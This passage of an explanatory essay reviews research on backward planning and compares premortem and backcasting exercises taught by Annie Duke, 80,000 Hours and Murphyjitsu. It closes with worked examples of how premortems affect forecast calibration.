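| Direction of planning | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Unspecified | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

On average, backward planners predicted almost exactly when they would finish, while everyone else was too optimistic. Wiese and colleagues conclude that the method changed people's predictions but not when they finished. But backward planners also finished about three-quarters of a day earlier than the others on average, which accounts for roughly half of the improvement in accuracy. The difference in finishing times wasn't statistically significant, so it may be chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a real effect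 on behaviour.

Whether planning backward helps people notice obstacles is less certain. It did in the two experiments with imaginary tasks, but not in the two with real projects. A pooled analysis in the same article found an overall increase, but its table gives almost identical figures for the first and fourth experiments on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

Wiese and colleagues found that planning backward made people less optimistic about when they would finish, but Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, found that backward planners were more optimistic about succeeding, were more motivated and felt less pressed for time. KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* reports that the research comprised five studies with about 300 students. Iasevoli (2018), in *Teach Students to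 Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*, describes two of them. In one, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real exam, and in the other, 60 Chinese business students did the same for an imaginary job interview. In both, the backward planners said they would put in more effort.

Park and colleagues looked at grades as well as intentions to work hard. In another of their studies, students planned for a real exam, and those who planned backward did significantly better, even though both groups had hoped for similar marks. The advantages of planning backward appeared only for complex goals with many steps.

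Later tests have been less favourable. Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, had 104 people put 19 tasks in order for a company event that was either one or six months away. Planning backward did not change their motivation, and they rated it harder than planning forward (4.8 compared with 3.4 out of 7). Planning backward did make them feel more likely to succeed when the event was six months away.

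Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, tested a looser exercise in which students imagined their ideal future selves and planned how to become them. Across three studies, Boulton found some evidence that planning backward increased motivation for short-term visions, but no evidence that it did so for long-term ones. Boulton advises companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

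## How forecasters and effective altruists are taught the method

Outside Duke's books, her pairing appears mainly in material for businesses. Intent HQ's *How to make better decisions* includes her version for teams, and Salt Light Coaching's *Your Decision Isn't Ready Until You've Killed It*, by a business coach who credits her, teaches both exercises. Effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, learn a similar pair of exercises with a different origin. That pair appears in *How to make career decisions* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that helped found the effective altruism community. Some effective altruists also learn Murphyjitsu, a repeated premortem from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Forecasting courses don't appear to teach Duke's pairing or anything very close to it.

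| Version | Imagined outcomes | Do people answer alone first? | Causes outside their control | What people estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's team version | Failure and success | Yes | Kept in a separate row | Likelihood of each reason |
| Alliance for Decision Education | Failure | No | Discarded | Likelihood and impact, from 1 to 10 each |
| 80,000 Hours | Success and failure, for each option | Usually a solo exercise | Allowed | Nothing |
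| Murphyjitsu | Failure, several times | Usually a solo exercise | Allowed | How surprising failure would be |

### Two versions for teams

Duke co-founded the Alliance for Decision Education, but its handout teaches only the premortem, not backcasting. A team sets aside one or two hours soon after outlining a project and holds a "brainstorm of doom". It scores each failure scenario for likelihood and for impact, discards any it has no control over, and adds the two scores. It then looks for solutions to the scenarios with the highest totals.

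Brainstorming together from the start is quick, and one person's idea can prompt another's. But the first few suggestions can influence everyone else's, and a junior employee who thinks the director's favourite feature will make the project fail has to say so in front of the director. In Duke's version, the employee writes it down before the discussion starts. This gives the facilitator a lot to sort, since eight people who each give 12 to 20 reasons produce between 96 and 160 of them.

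The Alliance's impact score separates small failures from large ones, whereas Duke's table counts a course that misses its target by one student the same as a course that nobody attends. But adding the likelihood and impact scores is a poor way to combine them. A near-certain nuisance that scores 10 for likelihood and 2 for impact totals 12, ahead of a less likely disaster that scores 3 and 8 and totals 11. Multiplying gives 20 and 24, which reverses the order. Multiplication is closer to the expected harm, provided that an 8 means about four times as much damage as a 2.

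Discarding uncontrollable causes keeps the team on things it can change and makes it harder to blame everything on bad luck. But it also keeps the team from preparing for events it can't prevent. The handout's example of an uncontrollable scenario is a natural disaster. The organisers of an outdoor fundraiser can't stop a storm, but they can reserve a hall. If they drop the storm from their list, they won't plan for the hall, and they may also think the event is safer than it is. Duke's version keeps the storm on the list, and Intent HQ also has the team discuss how to make good luck more likely.

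Intent HQ makes the doubtful claim that combining the members' answers in Duke's version gives the team access to the "outside view". Forecasters usually mean something else by this term. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, give the example of predicting how long a project will take by first asking how long similar projects typically take. Eight colleagues who have never run a course can pool their guesses without learning how often other charities fill their places, so a team that wants the outside view has to look up that record separately.

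### Choosing between careers

80,000 Hours calls its two exercises the "pre-mortem" and the "pre-party". Readers imagine each career option going far better than expected, then going badly, and ask what happened. An older 80,000 Hours article, *How to make tough career decisions*, starts with failure instead and has readers imagine regretting the decision two years later. The newer guide's sources include the Heaths' *Decisive* but nothing by Duke, so the pair probably comes from the Heaths' premortem and preparade. A third 80,000 Hours guide, *How to investigate your career uncertainties and make a judgement call*, uses only the premortem, as an optional way to reduce overconfidence and find problems with a plan.

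Duke's table covers one goal or decision at a time, while 80,000 Hours wants readers to compare several options, so imagining success serves a different purpose. Discussing upside and downside scenarios in the older article, 80,000 Hours argues that most of the good a person does often comes from a small chance of an outsized success, which people miss if they think only about typical outcomes.

Suppose someone can take a job at an established charity, where she would reliably help 200 people, or at a new one. At the new charity, she has a 60% chance of helping no one because it closes, a 35% chance of helping 100 people, and a 5% chance of helping 10,000. On average, she would help 535 people there (0.35 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000). If she did only a premortem, she would focus mostly on the 60% chance of failure and might turn down the better job.

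But that average depends almost entirely on the 5%, and she has just spent ten minutes explaining how the charity came to help 10,000 people. Explaining how an outcome came about tends to make it seem likelier. If the true chance is 1%, and the chance of helping 100 people is 39%, the average falls to 139 and the established charity is the better choice. A pre-party can help her notice that the outsized success is possible, but she needs another way to estimate its probability. 80,000 Hours gives separate advice on predictions, including base rates (how often something has happened in similar cases) and training in calibration, which means matching your stated confidence to how often you are right.

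In the older article, 80,000 Hours is also less suspicious of optimism than Duke is. Someone trying out a job for a couple of years can stay if it goes very well and leave if it doesn't, so 80,000 Hours thinks it's rational to favour the option with the best upside if the downsides are similar. It suggests ruling out options that could cause burnout, bankruptcy or a ruined reputation, since people can't easily recover from those. Duke's warnings about positive thinking seem more appropriate for a plan that is hard to abandon.

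### Murphyjitsu

The name combines jujitsu with Murphy's law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. LessWrong's *Murphyjitsu*, a page on an online forum about reasoning, gives four steps:

1. Make a plan.
2. Imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed.
3. Stop if this would be shocking.
4. Otherwise, picture the most likely way for the plan to fail, defend against it, and go back to step 2.

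The charity's director might first imagine that the course had missed its target. This wouldn't surprise her, because the advertising always goes out late. She books the advertising and imagines failure again. The most likely cause is now that students drop out after a few weeks, so she schedules the telephone calls. On the third round she thinks of the rival university and commissions the advanced module. She stops when the course's failure would baffle her.

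An ordinary premortem produces a long list of possible causes of failure, which a team can file away, as most of the game developers in Roose and colleagues' study more or less did. In Murphyjitsu, people must change the plan to deal with each cause before moving on to the next. They also test the new plan, since it might have a new weakness. But Murphyjitsu doesn't include a backcast, so people may miss things that would help the plan succeed but don't guard against a particular failure.

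Its weak point is the stopping rule. Surprise depends on how confident people were, so the most overconfident planner is shocked on the first round and stops there. A planner with a long shot may never be shocked enough to stop. Nobody should be shocked if the new charity in the career example closes, however many precautions its founders take, but the job there may still be the better choice. The rule suits plans that should work nearly every time, such as catching a flight or submitting an application.

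Surprise is also more reliable in some areas than in others. 80,000 Hours tells readers that gut instinct works best in predictable environments with rapid feedback and many chances to practise, and that choosing a career offers none of these. A person who has missed several flights has a fairly good sense of whether the next airport plan will work, but few people have chosen enough careers to judge a career plan the same way.

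The evidence for Murphyjitsu as a whole is anecdotal. In *I have the suspicion that everyone is secretly a master at Inner Sim*, one user estimates that spending a few minutes on a checklist based on it often raises the chance of reaching a goal by 10–20%. The estimate may be right, but the user can't know whether they would have reached the same goals without the checklist.

### When the failure is a wrong forecast

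A forecaster can do a premortem too, by imagining that an event turned out the opposite way and explaining why. A charity that realizes its advertising might be late can advertise earlier, but someone who predicts that a parliament will pass a bill usually can't help it pass, so the exercise can improve only the forecast. Under the Alliance's rule about control, such a person would have nothing to list. Explaining an outcome also tends to make it seem likelier. This matters more for a forecaster, whose answer it directly distorts, than for a planner, who may take a few unnecessary precautions.

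A forecaster can imagine that the bill failed without assuming the forecast was foolish. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 bills an 85% chance of passing, about 15 will fail. Imagining the failure is useful for checking whether 15% is large enough to cover all the ways this bill could fail.

Suppose that a forecaster who has given the bill 85% does a premortem and finds three ways for it to fail. The committee might run out of time (10%), a coalition partner might withdraw its support (8%), or the upper house might reject the bill (6%). If these are independent, and nothing else can stop the bill, its chance of passing is the chance that it avoids all three:

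0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 ≈ 0.78

So her list implies a forecast of about 78%, with a 22% chance of failure instead of 15%. She can see from the premortem that her numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

The causes might not be independent. An unpopular bill could easily lose both the coalition partner and the upper house. If the two smaller problems arose only when the committee also ran out of time, the chance of passing would be 90%. If no two of the problems could occur together, it would be 76%. Her original 85% falls within this range, so she could keep it if she thinks the causes overlap a lot. Any cause she left off the list would lower the forecast.

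Listing the causes separately may also have inflated the forecaster's estimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people usually give a higher total when they judge the parts of an event separately than when they judge the event as a whole. For example, their separate estimates for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes add up to more than their single estimate for death from natural causes. Some of the increase can make the total more accurate, because a list reminds people of things they had forgotten. But if each of the forecaster's three estimates is 50% too high, the correct figures are about 6.7%, 5.3% and 4%, which imply an 85% chance of passing, so her first answer was right and the premortem would have made it worse.

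A sensible precaution is to break down both outcomes. She might give the bill a 50% chance of passing as it stands, 25% of passing with amendments and 15% of passing as part of the budget. Those add up to 90%, and adding the 22% for failure gives 112%, which is impossible. Scaling both down in proportion gives a forecast of about 80% (90 ÷ 112). This assumes that she inflated both to the same degree, so 80% isn't necessarily right, but it depends less on which outcome she examined. She would have said 78% using the premortem alone and 90% using the backcast alone.

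Extra pessimism can also correct people's usual optimism without making their forecasts more accurate. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Only 30% finished by their best-guess date, and about half finished by their worst-case date. Yet the worst-case predictions were off by about as much as the best guesses, because some students were now too pessimistic. A premortem that made every forecast more pessimistic by the same amount could have a similar effect.

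### What forecasting courses include

Good Judgment sells workshops based on the methods of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence agency. Its 2019 brochure and a later one, both titled *Superforecasting Workshops*, list a calibration test, training against cognitive biases, practice in small teams and lessons on writing good questions. The practice covers the outside view and Fermi estimates, which break a hard quantity into parts that are easier to guess. Neither brochure mentions premortems or backcasting, though a trainer could use either in the session on biases.

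The later brochure says that 45 minutes of training against biases can raise accuracy by 6–11% when people go on to practise forecasting. Schoemaker and Tetlock report that an hour of training in the original project, covering probability, common biases and the outside view, improved accuracy by about 14% over a year. That figure compares trained forecasters, who did 41% better than random guessing, with untrained ones, who did 36% better. These are good results for a short course, but they measure the effect of the whole course and are not evidence that imagining failure or success helps in particular.

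An experiment by Schoemaker is more relevant to the pairing. He asked MBA students to estimate the ratio of United States gold medals to those of another leading country at the next summer Olympics, giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Some of them first listed reasons why the ratio might be higher than in the past and reasons why it might be lower, including boycotts, illness, better training and drugs. Their ranges were significantly wider than the other students', often by more than half.

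The students looked for reasons in both directions, but they considered what *might* happen, so this wasn't a premortem or a backcast. Schoemaker and Tetlock don't say whether the wider ranges contained the right answer more often. The wider ranges probably did, since people commonly find that at least half of their 90% ranges miss. The experiment also suggests that someone forecasting a quantity would do better to use the two lists to widen the range than to argue over which way to move the best guess.
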